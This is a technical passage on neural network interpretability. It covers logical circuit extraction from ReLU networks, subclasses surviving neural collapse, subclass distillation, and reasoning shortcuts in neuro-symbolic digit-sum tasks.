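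*Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data* (2022) reports that Lyu and colleagues proved a similar result for a narrower case, two-layer networks with leaky ReLUs, which pass on a small fraction of a negative sum instead of zero. They showed that on symmetric data that a linear classifier can separate, an idealised form of gradient descent converges to the linear classifier with the largest distance to the nearest training point. The proof does not cover nine-layer networks with ordinary ReLUs, for which the evidence remains experimental.

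On the second dataset, the nine-layer network reduced to an OR of six linear classifiers. It labels a point "False" only where all six classifiers output "False", so that region is convex and has at most six straight sides. Greater depth added patterns without complicating the boundary. The three-, six- and nine-layer networks had 121, 166 and 622 patterns in total, but only ten, eight and six at the boundary. Each unit switches on or off along a line in the plane, which may bend, and the decision boundary can bend only where it crosses such a line. In the trained networks, most of these lines ran parallel to the boundary, like the layers of an onion.

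Some circuits were larger. On the third dataset, the nine-layer network had 144 boundary patterns out of 2,884. Theorem 2 pairs each boundary pattern for μ with each one for τ, which allows up to 144², or 20,736, linear tests. Some of these may coincide, but an exact circuit can still be too large for anyone to read.

### Finding the patterns at the boundary

To list the boundary patterns, Snyder and Vishwanath place a fine grid over the input plane and run the network at every grid point. If a pattern occurs at points labelled "True" and at points labelled "False", the boundary runs through the region where that pattern holds. A grid that is too coarse can miss a small region, and Theorem 2 does not guarantee an exact circuit if a boundary pattern is missing.

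A direct search is infeasible for images, because a grid over 784 pixels would have about 10^236 points even with only two brightness values per pixel. The researchers therefore added a linear layer of four to six units before the first hidden layer of their digit networks, and searched over the values of these units. All the information about the image has to pass through this layer, so the circuits describe networks that were built to be searchable. The researchers say that how to calculate boundary patterns efficiently from the weights is an open problem.

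Later work has made some progress on the geometry. The methods in *SkelEx and BoundEx* (2023) calculate a ReLU network's decision boundary analytically, while most earlier methods search for it numerically. But a general solution for large networks is unlikely to be easy. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that counting the regions in which a network is linear is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so no efficient algorithm is known or expected. This result applies to the worst case and to counting all regions, so a trained network with few patterns at its boundary could be easier.

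Another approach collects patterns from data. *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (2026) records which hidden units are on for the training examples of each class and expresses the permitted patterns as Boolean polynomial equations. Its experiments include MNIST. Running training examples through a network takes little compute, but the patterns they produce are not guaranteed to hold for every possible input.

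### One network, two circuits

Snyder and Vishwanath prove that one can exchange the order of the maxima and minima, and therefore of the ORs and ANDs. The final label stays the same, but the intermediate classifiers can change completely. A network with four hidden units shows how much:

N(x) = R(x) + R(−x) − 2R(x − 2) − 2R(−x − 2) − 1

The network answers "True" for numbers from 1 to 3 and from −3 to −1. We can think of these ranges as two natural groups that share a label, as 7s and 9s share "5–9". The boundary points are −3, −1, 1 and 3. At each of these points, one of the two units with positive weights, R(x) or R(−x), is on, and at most one of the other two units is on. Combining these possibilities gives six linear tests.

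| | Neither R(x − 2) nor R(−x − 2) on | R(x − 2) on | R(−x − 2) on | Whole row joined by AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R(x) on | x ≥ 1 | x ≤ 3 | x ≥ −1 | 1 ≤ x ≤ 3 |
| R(−x) on | x ≤ −1 | x ≤ 1 | x ≥ −3 | −3 ≤ x ≤ −1 |
| Whole column joined by OR | x ≤ −1 or x ≥ 1 | x ≤ 3 | x ≥ −3 | |

A circuit that works along the rows first has one intermediate classifier for each group and joins them with an OR. A circuit that works down the columns first has classifiers for "outside the gap in the middle", "not too large" and "not too small", joined by an AND, but none for either group. Both circuits are exact and come from the same weights.

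The network treats the groups separately. The sum R(x) − 2R(x − 2) is at least 1 only for numbers from 1 to 3, so a simple rule can decode that group from the hidden layer. Setting these two units to zero changes the answer for that group to "False" and doesn't change the answer for the other group. A researcher who had only the second circuit would miss this separation. They could also see structure that isn't there, because an intermediate classifier need not correspond to anything the network computes. For example, the test "x ≥ −1" in the table combines R(x) being on with R(−x − 2) being on, but no input turns both on.

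Despite this example, it is still meaningful that Snyder and Vishwanath found intermediate classifiers for individual digits in their MNIST circuits, because each such classifier is a real part of a circuit that gives exactly the same answers as the network. But another circuit for the same network might not contain a classifier for that digit, and examining a circuit is no substitute for intervening on the network's hidden activity.

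*Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026) keeps the connection to the units by using a different logic, in which truth values can be anywhere between 0 and 1. "x and y" has the value max(0, x + y − 1), which is a ReLU applied to x + y − 1, and "not x" has the value 1 − x. The paper's extraction method produces a layered graph in which each node carries the formula that the corresponding unit computes. The whole graph reproduces the network's numerical output for inputs between 0 and 1.

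Zhang and Bölcskei prove that, apart from certain degenerate cases, two ReLU networks compute the same function on these inputs exactly when the axioms of the logic can transform one network's formula into the other's. For example, R(1 − R(1 − x)) and R(x) − R(x − 1) are equal for every x, although the first needs two hidden layers and the second only one. The theorem describes all the ways in which networks that compute the same function can differ, but it does not identify one formula as the correct description of that function.

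### Reading logic directly from the weights

If many formulas fit the same function, which of them do a particular network's weights implement? Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, approach this by looking at which weights are positive and which are negative. They trained small networks on logical formulas they had chosen, so they could check their findings against a known answer.

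One formula had 16 yes/no inputs, grouped into eight pairs, and was true if both inputs of at least one pair were true. The network had 16 hidden units, enough to give each pair its own unit, but training spread the pairs over overlapping sets of units. Six units had positive weights for both of the paired inputs x₃ and x₁₁. Each computed roughly R(x₃ + x₁₁ − b), with a positive b large enough that the result exceeds zero only if both inputs are true. One of the six also responded to three other pairs. Inputs from different pairs, such as x₃ and x₄, shared only two of the units that pushed the output toward "True", and a unit with a negative output weight cancelled much of their effect.

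Adler and colleagues could read the formula from the weights, even though they could not interpret single units. For each input, they looked for the other input whose first-layer weights were most similar in size, and guessed that the two formed a pair. With enough training data, this nearly always recovered the whole formula without running the network.

They also trained a network on an AND of eight ORs, such as "(x₃ or x₁₁) and (x₉ or x₁₂) and …". The hidden layer detected pairs in which both inputs were false, rather than computing the ORs as they had expected, and any such pair pushed the answer to "False". The two procedures are equivalent by De Morgan's laws, but they could tell from the weights which one the network used. In Snyder and Vishwanath's method, the researcher decides whether ORs or ANDs come first.

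In another task, as in the digit problem, the label left out information that an intermediate step might contain. A network received 128 zeros and ones and learned to answer whether four ones occurred in a row, without being told where. For each stretch of four neighbouring inputs, Adler and colleagues identified the hidden units with positive weights on that stretch and used their activity to predict the positions of any runs. They predicted the complete list of positions correctly for 82.6% of test strings. About half of the strings had no run of four, so the correct list for these was empty. The reported error rates imply about 72% accuracy on strings that did contain a run. The hidden layer therefore largely contains the positions, but this method recovers them only approximately, unlike the logical circuit, which is exact.

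A successful readout also does not prove that training created a special code. In *Compressed Computation* (2025), a small network learned to compute many ANDs at once, and the pattern of its readout weights was similar when the first layer stayed frozen at random values. A readout can approximate AND from enough random combinations of the inputs. Adler and colleagues have stronger evidence, because they found the predicted sign patterns more often than in random weights. However, most of their evidence comes from networks with one hidden layer and inputs that are already true or false, while the pixels of a handwritten digit are not true-or-false statements.

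## Subclasses that appear in networks trained on coarse labels

Snyder and Vishwanath found individual digits in circuits for a few small networks, all trained on one dataset. If this reflects a general tendency, other networks should also distinguish categories that their training labels merge. A coarse label merges several natural categories, called its subclasses. For example, the subclasses of the label "5–9" are the digits 5 through 9. Researchers can look for the tendency in any dataset with detailed labels. They merge the labels, train a network only on the merged ones, and then use the detailed labels to check which subclasses they can tell apart in the network's hidden activity.

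### Neural collapse

A well-documented effect called neural collapse gives reason to expect the subclasses to disappear. Papyan and colleagues described it in 2020. Late in training, once a network classifies all its training images correctly, the last hidden layer's activations for images with the same label converge towards a single point.

*Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) defines full collapse by three conditions. Here z_i is the last hidden layer's activity for image i, y_i is the image's label, and μ_c is the average z_i over all images with label c.

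- Every image sits at the average for its label, so z_i = μ_(y_i).
- The label averages, measured from their common centre, have equal lengths and form equal angles with each other. Two labels lie in opposite directions, and five labels lie 104.5° apart.
- The output weights for label c point in the same direction as its average.

If the network in the running example collapsed fully, every 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 in the training set would produce the same activity, and no probe could pick out the 7s from that activity. Earlier layers could still distinguish the digits. But *Neural Collapse by Design* notes that standard training does not enforce full collapse in practice.

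Many proofs of neural collapse treat the last layer's activity for each training image as a free variable, so the loss depends only on the labels. A real network has to compute that activity from the pixels. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, took the data into account for a three-layer network. They proved that when the training loss and its gradient are both small, the variation within each label is also small. Subclasses could still account for the variation that remains.

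A probe can work with very little variation. Researchers usually measure collapse by the quantity

NC₁ = (1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B^†)

where C is the number of labels, Σ_W is the covariance of the activity within labels, Σ_B is the covariance of the label averages, and † marks a pseudo-inverse. For a layer with a single unit, this is the variance within labels divided by the variance between them and by C. Suppose the unit gives 1.01 for 7s and 0.99 for 9s, which share a label, and −0.99 for 2s and −1.01 for 3s, which share the other. The variance is 0.0001 within labels and 1 between them, so NC₁ is 0.00005 and the collapse looks almost complete. Yet a threshold at 1 separates the 7s from the 9s without error.

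### Ten classes under five labels

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) looked for such remaining structure in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. They merged the classes into five pairs: airplane and dog, automobile and frog, bird and horse, cat and ship, deer and truck. The pairs are based on the order in which the dataset lists its classes, so they have no particular meaning. The researchers then trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on the five labels.

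During training, the researchers measured the average squared distance between the last-layer activity of images from each pair of original classes. Under full collapse, an airplane would be as close to a dog, which had the same coarse label, as to another airplane. The distances within each original class shrank first, so the activity formed ten clusters although the network had only five labels. After the network reached 100% accuracy on the training images, the activity contracted towards five points, as neural collapse predicts. But airplanes remained closer to each other than to dogs, even after 1,000 passes through the training data.

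The researchers also tried the reverse by splitting each of the ten classes at random to give twenty labels. The split had no basis in the photographs, so the network could fit the labels only by memorising which images belonged to which half. Again ten clusters appeared first. Later the activity moved towards twenty clusters, but the two halves of a class stayed closer to each other than to other classes.

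To measure how much of the original classification survived under the five labels, Yang and colleagues tried to reconstruct it without using the ten labels:

1. They ran the training images through the trained network and recorded the activity of the last hidden layer.
2. For each of the five labels, they reduced the activity to two coordinates with t-SNE, a method that draws points from a high-dimensional space on a plane and tries to keep close neighbours together.
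3. They divided the points for each label into two groups with k-means, which searches for groups whose members lie close to the group's centre. This produced ten groups without names.
4. They trained a linear classifier to predict an image's group from the full last-layer activity, without the t-SNE coordinates.
5. They tried every way of matching the groups to the ten classes and reported the highest accuracy on the test images.

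The accuracy was over 93%, about the same as for a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. Guessing between the two classes within the correct coarse label would give 50%. Choosing the best match in the last step helps little, because with random groups it could raise the accuracy only slightly above 50%.

The researchers also helped k-means in a more important way, by giving it the number of classes, two per label. If they had asked for three groups, it would have returned three, whether or not the photographs contained a third class. The experiment therefore shows that the division into original classes stands out when one looks for two groups, but not that someone could have worked out the number of classes from the network's activity.

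### When the subclasses survive

The result depends on the network. Yang and colleagues found the same structure in DenseNet-121, another network with many connections between distant layers, but not in VGG, an older design without such shortcuts. In VGG, classes with the same label were nearly as close to each other as images of a single class, even early in training. The shortcuts may explain the difference, but the researchers do not identify the cause. They also tried nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay on ResNet-18, and some gave clearer subclasses than others. The photographs and labels were the same throughout, so the data alone cannot determine whether the subclasses survive.

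Similarity between subclasses also affects whether a network separates them. CIFAR-100's creators grouped its 100 classes into 20 natural superclasses of five, such as "aquatic mammals". When Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on these 20 labels, it separated only some of the original classes. In the last layer, bicycles and motorcycles overlapped but were apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains, which had the same label. Crabs and lobsters also overlapped, while the other three invertebrates with their label were easier to distinguish. When the researchers instead grouped the 100 classes at random, the network separated the classes under each label much better.

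The researchers take this as a sign that ResNet-18's similarities between classes agree well with people's. This evidence is less secure than the 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 because it comes from visually inspecting t-SNE plots for a few superclasses. Still, it suggests where to expect a match. The halves 0–4 and 5–9 group digits by value rather than shape, so they are more like random merges than natural superclasses, which makes them a favourable case for finding digits. Within a half, digits that look alike, such as 7 and 9, are probably harder to separate than 6 and 7.

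### Why units align with clusters

Yang and colleagues proved for a simple model that training can separate clusters that share a label. The inputs come from four clusters of equal size. An input from cluster p is the cluster's mean μ_p plus Gaussian noise. The four means are at right angles to each other and have the same length τ. Clusters 1 and 2 have the label +1, and clusters 3 and 4 have the label −1.

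The network has one hidden layer. Unit r computes the weighted sum w_r · x and outputs σ(w_r · x), where σ(z) = z³/3 for z between −1 and 1. The network adds up the unit outputs, with output weights fixed at 1. The loss for an output f and label y is −yf/2, so gradient descent raises the output for clusters 1 and 2 and lowers it for clusters 3 and 4.

The quantity to follow is a unit's alignment with a cluster mean, ζ_p = w_r · μ_p. Each training example x with label +1 moves the unit's weights in the direction of x, by an amount proportional to (w_r · x)², the slope of σ. The examples in cluster 1 share the mean μ_1, so their effects on ζ_1 add up. Those in the other clusters hardly affect it, because their means are at right angles to μ_1. With learning rate η, each training step therefore changes the alignment with cluster 1 by approximately

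Δζ_1 = ητ²ζ_1²/8

The same equation holds separately for ζ_2. After t steps, the alignment is about 1/(1/ζ(0) − ητ²t/8), where ζ(0) is its random starting value. A positive alignment grows faster as it gets larger, and a negative one shrinks towards zero.

Suppose a unit starts with ζ_1 = 0.1 and ζ_2 = 0.05, and training continues until ητ²t/8 equals 8. Then ζ_1 grows to 1/(10 − 8) = 0.5, but ζ_2 grows only to 1/(20 − 8) = 0.083. Because the unit outputs the cube, its response to the mean of cluster 1 rises from 8 times its response to the mean of cluster 2 to 216 times. If ζ_2 had started at −0.05, it would have shrunk to −0.036, and the unit would barely respond to cluster 2. Other units start with the opposite preference and come to respond to cluster 2.

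The noise in a single example has much less influence on the weights, since no other example shares it. Two inputs from cluster 1 therefore produce nearly the same hidden activity, while an input from cluster 2 produces different activity. According to the theorem, this holds with high probability when there are many dimensions and suitable amounts of noise and data.

The proof covers the early part of training, when the weighted sums are still small, so it explains why subclasses can appear then but not why traces of them survive neural collapse in ResNet-18. It also assumes that the clusters are far apart. In related experiments with eight clusters and four labels, Yang and colleagues confirmed that subclasses separated clearly only if they were different enough. The separation also increased with the number of input dimensions and hidden units.

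### Ten output slots for two labels

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2020), in *Subclass Distillation*, used the digit task from the running example, which they call MNIST-2x5, to improve distillation. In distillation, a small "student" network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". These probabilities carry more information when there are many classes, because they show which wrong answers the teacher assigns higher probability. Two labels provide little of this information, so the researchers made the teacher divide each label into subclasses.

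The teacher has ten output slots, five for "0–4" and five for "5–9". It computes a probability for each slot and adds up the five for each label. The cross-entropy loss depends only on these two sums. For an image of a 7, a probability of 0.95 in one "5–9" slot and zero in the other four gives the same loss as 0.19 in each of the five.

The researchers tested how well the slots fitted the true subclasses on CIFAR-2x5, which merges airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer into one label and dog, frog, horse, ship and truck into the other. They assigned each image to its most probable slot, then matched the slots to the ten classes to maximize accuracy. They used a ResNet-20 and averaged the results over three runs.

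| Training | Accuracy on two labels | Accuracy on ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten labels | 95.6% | 93.5% |
| Two labels, ten slots | 94.2% | 39.3% |
| Two labels, ten slots, auxiliary loss | 94.2% | 64.6% |

Guessing the class from the label alone would give 20% accuracy. With the slots alone, the network did better, but it left many slots almost unused. The entropy of slot use was 1.87 bits, equivalent to using between three and four slots equally often.

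The auxiliary loss counteracts this. Let v_i be the list of ten slot scores for image i before the network turns them into probabilities, rescaled to a mean of zero and a variance of one. For a batch of n images, the auxiliary loss is

L_aux = −(1/n) Σ_i log [ exp(v_i · v_i / T) / ((1/n) Σ_j exp(v_i · v_j / T)) ]

where T is a constant. The rescaling fixes the numerator, so training can lower the loss only by making the scores for different images less alike. It does so by spreading the images over the slots. Entropy rose to 3.19 bits, equivalent to about nine slots in equal use, and accuracy on the ten classes rose to 64.6%. Most of the errors in the best run were confusions among cats, birds and deer. For comparison, the best method without any labels at the time reached 57.6%.

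For MNIST-2x5, Müller and colleagues show a picture of the digits in each slot but give no percentage. An informal reimplementation, cybertronai's *MNIST-2x5 subclass distillation*, uses a smaller network and a different auxiliary loss, which rewards even use of the slots and a confident choice for each image. Across five random starts, its students recovered the digit for an average of 73.6% of test images (range 67.1% to 82.9%). The best result came from the start used to tune the auxiliary loss, and the other four averaged 71.3%. A much stronger reward for confident choices reduced recovery to 21%, because nearly all images with the same label then ended up in one slot.

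This differs from the spontaneous separation in ResNet-18 because the auxiliary loss rewards the network for distinguishing images with the same label, and the researchers supplied the right number of slots. But the loss does not specify how to divide the images. The network could also have filled the slots by sorting the digits by slant or stroke thickness, so the match with the true classes still reflects something about the images and the network. The 39.3% without the auxiliary loss may understate what the network had learned, since it was measured at the slots, not at the hidden layer before them.

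Müller and colleagues also experimented with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes/no attributes. They trained a network to distinguish men from women, with ten slots for each, and found slots in which blond hair was unusually common or rare. Here the number of slots did not correspond to a known set of subclasses. These results are weaker evidence than a match for all ten digits, because 20 slots and 39 other attributes make 780 possible pairings, and a few could fit well by chance.

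The subclasses also helped with the coarse task. In MNIST-2x5, a student trained on the two labels misclassified 1.57% of images. Learning from the teacher's two label probabilities reduced this to 1.23%, and learning from all ten slots reduced it to 0.93%. Learning about digits is therefore useful even when a network only has to report the half, but these results do not establish that a network trained on the halves alone uses digits.

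Later work avoids the slots and looks for subclasses in the teacher's last hidden layer, as Yang and colleagues did. In *Linear Projections of Teacher Embeddings for Few-Class Distillation* (2024), Loo, Iliopoulos and colleagues trained teachers on CIFAR-100 with only two labels, for odd and even class numbers. They then clustered the hidden activity and trained students on the clusters. With one type of student, accuracy on the two labels was 72.9% after ordinary distillation, 77.4% with clusters from t-SNE and k-means, and 86.4% with the true classes in place of clusters. Another type of student did worse with k-means alone than with ordinary distillation. These figures measure the clusters only indirectly, but they suggest that each label's fifty classes were much harder to recover than the two classes per label in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

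### Training that erases subclasses

Some training methods separate subclasses and then merge them again. Supervised contrastive learning, for example, trains a network on pairs of images, using a loss that falls when images with the same label have similar representations and images with different labels have dissimilar ones. If the network can give each image any representation, the loss is lowest when all images with the same label have the same representation, which is called class collapse.

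Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, trained a ResNet-18 in this way on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100. At various points in training, they used a linear probe to predict the 100 original classes of test images. The probe's accuracy rose for about 200 passes through the training data, reaching around 80% for some classes, and then fell, but accuracy on the 20 superclasses did not. A network trained with this loss ended at 26.1% on the 100 classes. Guessing at random among the five classes in the correct superclass would give 20%.

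Their theory shows that the loss alone does not explain this decline. It uses a linear network and artificial data, in which one direction of the input gives the label, such as dog or cat, and another gives a subclass, such as fluffy or not. Every solution with the lowest possible loss gives all training images of dogs the same representation. But some of these solutions still respond to fluffiness, and on each training image, the response to that image's random noise exactly cancels the response to fluffiness. New images have different noise, which does not cancel it, so a probe can distinguish fluffy dogs from other dogs almost perfectly. The solution with the smallest weights does not respond to fluffiness when fluffy and non-fluffy animals are balanced around zero.

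The last step in Xue and colleagues' argument is a conjecture that gradient descent moves towards such simple solutions and therefore makes the network unlearn the subclasses. If they are right, a preference for simplicity can make a network lose human concepts as well as learn them. For example, fluffiness is easy to learn and meaningful to people, but a network that only has to tell dogs from cats has a simpler solution without it.

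The decline seems to conflict with the traces that Yang and colleagues found after 1,000 passes. The experiments differ in both their loss functions and their labels. Natural superclasses merge similar classes, which ResNet-18 separated poorly even with ordinary training. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the decline is due to the contrastive loss.

Researchers can preserve the subclasses by changing the loss. When Xue and colleagues added a term that compares altered copies of the same image without using labels, accuracy on the 100 classes rose from 26.1% to 41.4%. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, showed that spreading out images with the same label is not enough. A loss that only measures spread stays the same if any two of these images swap places, so it cannot favour an arrangement that keeps subclasses together. Two spread-out arrangements differed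 by 35.4 percentage points in how well a classifier could learn the subclasses from them. The researchers therefore combined a term for spread with training the network to preserve enough detail to reconstruct the image, which improved subclass accuracy by 11.1 points on average over five datasets. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) still describes the precise mechanism of class collapse as not fully understood.

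### Information that the output may ignore

*BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes a network with many more labels, trained to match images of organisms with the text of their taxonomic labels. After extensive training, the network still represented differences in appearance within a species, in directions at right angles to the differences between species. The paper attributes this to the text, which reflects the biological hierarchy, whereas an ordinary classifier has a separate set of adjustable weights for each label.

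Directions at right angles to the label differences could also hold subclass information that the classifier does not use. Its last layer computes a score w · h + b from the hidden activity h. If the difference δ between two subclasses is at right angles to w, then w · (h + δ) = w · h, and the score does not change. A probe whose weights point along δ can still distinguish the subclasses perfectly. Even a difference that changes the score may be too small to matter, like the one between 1.01 and 0.99 in the one-unit example.

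The CIFAR-10 experiment therefore establishes the first grade of match, which is that the concept can be decoded. The linear classifier does not show that each class has its own direction, since it only has to give the correct class the highest score. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Müller and colleagues changed the hidden activity to test whether the network's answer would change with it.

The network could still use the subclasses in earlier layers. In the model with four clusters, the output is the sum of the hidden units, so switching off the units that respond to cluster 1 would lower the output for that cluster and hardly affect the output for cluster 2. A corresponding test on ResNet-18 would remove whatever distinguishes dogs in an earlier layer and check whether only dogs lose the label they share with airplanes.

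## When the task's labels determine the digits: sums and parities

Unlike the labels 0–4 and 5–9, labels that depend on two digits can require a network to tell a 7 from a 9. If the network has to report the sum of two handwritten digits, replacing a 7 with a 9 raises the correct answer by two. A few lines of algebra often show whether the sums allow the network more than one way of reading the digits.

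### A digit reader that learns from sums

Researchers study this question with neuro-symbolic models, which combine a neural network with a logical or arithmetic rule, usually written by people. In MNIST-Add, a standard test for such models, the input is a pair of MNIST images. For each image, a network gives every digit from 0 to 9 a probability, and a fixed rule then adds the two digits. The training data contain the sum of each pair, such as 12 for a 7 and a 5, but no labels for the individual digits.

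Let p₁(a) be the network's probability that the first image shows the digit a, and p₂(b) its probability that the second shows b. The model's probability for the sum y is

P(y) = Σ p₁(a) p₂(b), over all a and b with a + b = y

and training lowers −log P(y) for the correct sum. Suppose the images show a 0 and a 1. The network gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9 for the first image and 0.8 for the second, and the rest goes to the other of these two digits. The sum 1 can arise as 0 + 1 or as 1 + 0, so P(1) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A network that took the 0 for a 1 and the 1 for a 0, with the same confidence, would also reach 0.74. On this example alone, both networks have the same loss.

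The rule receives only the digits that the network outputs, so the model's answer depends on them by design. This guarantees part of the third grade of match, but it does not guarantee that the output "7" stands for images of 7s.

A concept is identifiable if the training labels and the architecture determine it uniquely. Otherwise, training can produce a model that fits the training labels as well as any model could but whose concepts differ from the true ones. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) calls this a reasoning shortcut and gives the example of a car that has to stop for red lights and pedestrians. A model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops every time. But if an ambulance reuses the model's concepts with an added rule that red lights can be ignored in an emergency, it may drive towards the pedestrians.

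To count the shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues describe a reading as a function α, which turns the true digits g into the digits that the network reports. If β is the rule, the number of readings that fit all the training labels is

Σ_α 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data}

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. One of these readings is correct and the rest are shortcuts. The formula assumes that every image leaves no doubt about its digit and that the network reads all images of a digit alike. It also shows where shortcuts come from. The count depends on the rule, on the combinations of digits in the data, and on the architecture, which limits the available readings. The fourth factor is the training loss, since an extra term in the loss can rule out some readings.

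### Sums that leave one reading

In MNIST-Add, the number of ways to assign digits that fit the sums depends heavily on the architecture. Suppose one network receives both images together and may output any two digits. It could then read a 3 and a 5 as two 4s, or as 0 and 8. Nine ordered pairs of digits add up to 8, and the network could map each of them to any of the nine. Multiplying the options for all 100 pairs gives about 5 × 10^78 assignments that fit every sum.

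Now suppose that the same network reads each image separately, and let r(a) be the digit it assigns to images of a. The training labels require r(a) + r(b) = a + b for every pair in the data. If a pair contains two images of a, then 2r(a) = 2a, so r(a) = a. When the data include all 100 pairs, this holds for every digit, so only the correct reading fits the labels.

The labels can determine the digits even if no training pair contains two equal digits. If d(a) = r(a) − a is the error on digit a, then every training pair (a, b) requires d(a) = −d(b). If the data contain 1 + 2, 2 + 3 and 1 + 3, then d(1) = −d(2) = d(3) = −d(1), so all three errors must be zero. More generally, suppose we draw a line between two digits whenever they occur together in a training pair. A pair of equal digits then gives a closed route with one step, from the digit back to itself. Any closed route with an odd number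 of steps forces the error to zero for every digit connected to it.

Even two separate networks, one for each position, would have to identify the digits correctly. The sums would still be right if the first network's outputs were all t too high and the second's all t too low. But for a 9, the first network would then have to output more than 9 if t were positive, and the second would have to if t were negative.

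### Sums that leave three

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, use a reduced task called MNIST-Half, which has only the digits 0 to 4 and four sums in its training data:

0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5, 2 + 4 = 6

The first sum fixes r(0) = 0, and the next gives r(1) = 1. The other two sums require r(3) = 5 − r(2) and r(4) = 6 − r(2), which leaves r(2) free. If r(2) were 0 or 1, r(4) would be above 4, so three readings remain.

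| Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | correct |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2s and 4s get the same reading |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1s and 3s get the same reading |

The readings (3, 2, 3) and (4, 1, 2) are reasoning shortcuts. Adding a million more images of the same four sums would not rule them out, but adding a single new combination would. For example, 3 + 4 = 7 requires 11 − 2r(2) = 7, so r(2) = 2. A model with a shortcut gives wrong sums only for combinations outside its training data. For 2 + 2, it outputs 6 with the first shortcut and 8 with the second.

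### Parity needs only odd and even

In MNIST-SumParity, the label records only whether the sum of the two digits is odd or even. The network can output 1 for every odd digit and 0 for every even one. For a 7 and a 4, it then outputs 1 and 0, whose sum is odd, just as the true sum, 11, is odd.

When the network uses the same reader for both digits and the data contain every pair, two kinds of solution fit all the labels. The reader can map each odd digit to any odd digit and each even digit to any even one, or it can swap odd and even throughout, because changing the parity of both digits leaves the parity of their sum unchanged. Each kind allows five choices for each of the ten digits, so there are 2 × 5^10 = 19,531,250 solutions. More data cannot reduce this number, because every pair is already included.

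Like the labels 0–4 and 5–9, parity divides the digits into two sets of five, so it also allows 2,704 groupings of the ten digits. The sum allows only the grouping that keeps all ten digits separate.

### What trained networks do

These are counts of the readings that fit the labels, but training might still favour the correct one. Marconato and colleagues tested this with three neuro-symbolic systems: DeepProbLog, which computes the probability of each label exactly from the rule, and Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks, which penalise a network for breaking the rule. The training data contained every combination. For each system, they trained networks until they had 30 that fitted the labels almost perfectly, then checked the concepts those networks had learned.

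When the networks could process both MNIST images together, between 82.9% and 100% of them learned a shortcut, depending on the system. On a second task, the parity of three bits, all of them did. When the researchers made the networks process each digit or bit separately, none learned a shortcut on either task. Parity allows many wrong readings of two digits, but it allows none of three bits if the same reader is used for each bit. Such a reader can read a bit in only four ways: correctly, reversed, always as 0 or always as 1. Reversing three bits reverses their parity, so only the correct reading fits.

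Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, measured in more detail how well a shared reader learns digits from sums. Xu trained ten small image networks on 6,000 random pairs each, without digit labels, and tested them all on the same 2,000 new pairs. Both digits were correct in 96.77% of the 20,000 test cases, and no network reached a correct sum from wrong digits.

The 96.77% accuracy is the more informative of these two results. At that accuracy, a network misreads about 1.6% of single digits. If the errors are independent, it misreads both digits in only about five of the 20,000 cases, and few of those errors would cancel. So we would expect any model this accurate to produce few or no correct sums from wrong digits. The accuracy itself shows that gradient descent found the one reading of the digits that the labels allow, but the model started with ten outputs per image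 and the rule of addition, which an ordinary network trained on sums would not have.

Xu also trained networks on products. The labels again determine the digits, because r(a)² = a² for two equal digits. The networks read both digits correctly in 96.99% of cases, but in 94 cases they reached the right product through wrong digits. All 94 were pairs with a product of zero. The model's probability for that product is

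P(0) = 1 − (1 − p₁(0))(1 − p₂(0))

If the network assigns a probability of 99% to the first image being a 0, then P(0) is at least 0.99 regardless of its output for the second image. Misreading a 3 as an 8 in the second image therefore adds almost nothing to the loss.

These 94 cases, which Xu calls shortcuts, differ from the shortcuts in MNIST-Half, where a network misreads every 2 and still fits all the training data. The networks here read digits well but make occasional mistakes that the label does not reveal. Multiplication by zero explains where these mistakes occur. Xu confirmed this by relabelling the digits so that 7 took the role of zero, and all 33 such mistakes then occurred at 7. Multiplication by zero does not fully explain how many there are. Independent errors at each network's own error rates would have produced 6.2 cases per network, but Xu found 9.4. The difference may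 arise because training does not correct these mistakes, though Xu did not measure this directly.

### When the model learns the rule as well

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, let the model learn the rule together with the digits instead of fixing the rule in advance. The names of the digits then become arbitrary. A model can output "3" for every 7 and "7" for every 3, as long as its learned rule makes the same swap. A researcher can rename the digits afterwards, so Bortolotti and colleagues count such a model as correct. They call it a joint reasoning shortcut when a model fits the labels perfectly but no renaming makes both its concepts and its rule correct.

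A model that learns its own rule has far more ways to go wrong. For the parity task with few digits, they counted 63 reasoning shortcuts when the rule is given and about 111,000 joint shortcuts when it is learned. (Their text gives the range as 0 to 4, but the counts fit the four digits 0 to 3.) For the largest version they counted, the numbers are about 262,000 with the rule given and 5 × 10^20 with it learned. Most of that increase comes from entries in the learned rule that the model never uses, such as the answer for a digit it never reports. If those entries are ignored, the largest version has about 4.2 million joint shortcuts, which is still sixteen times as many as with a fixed rule.

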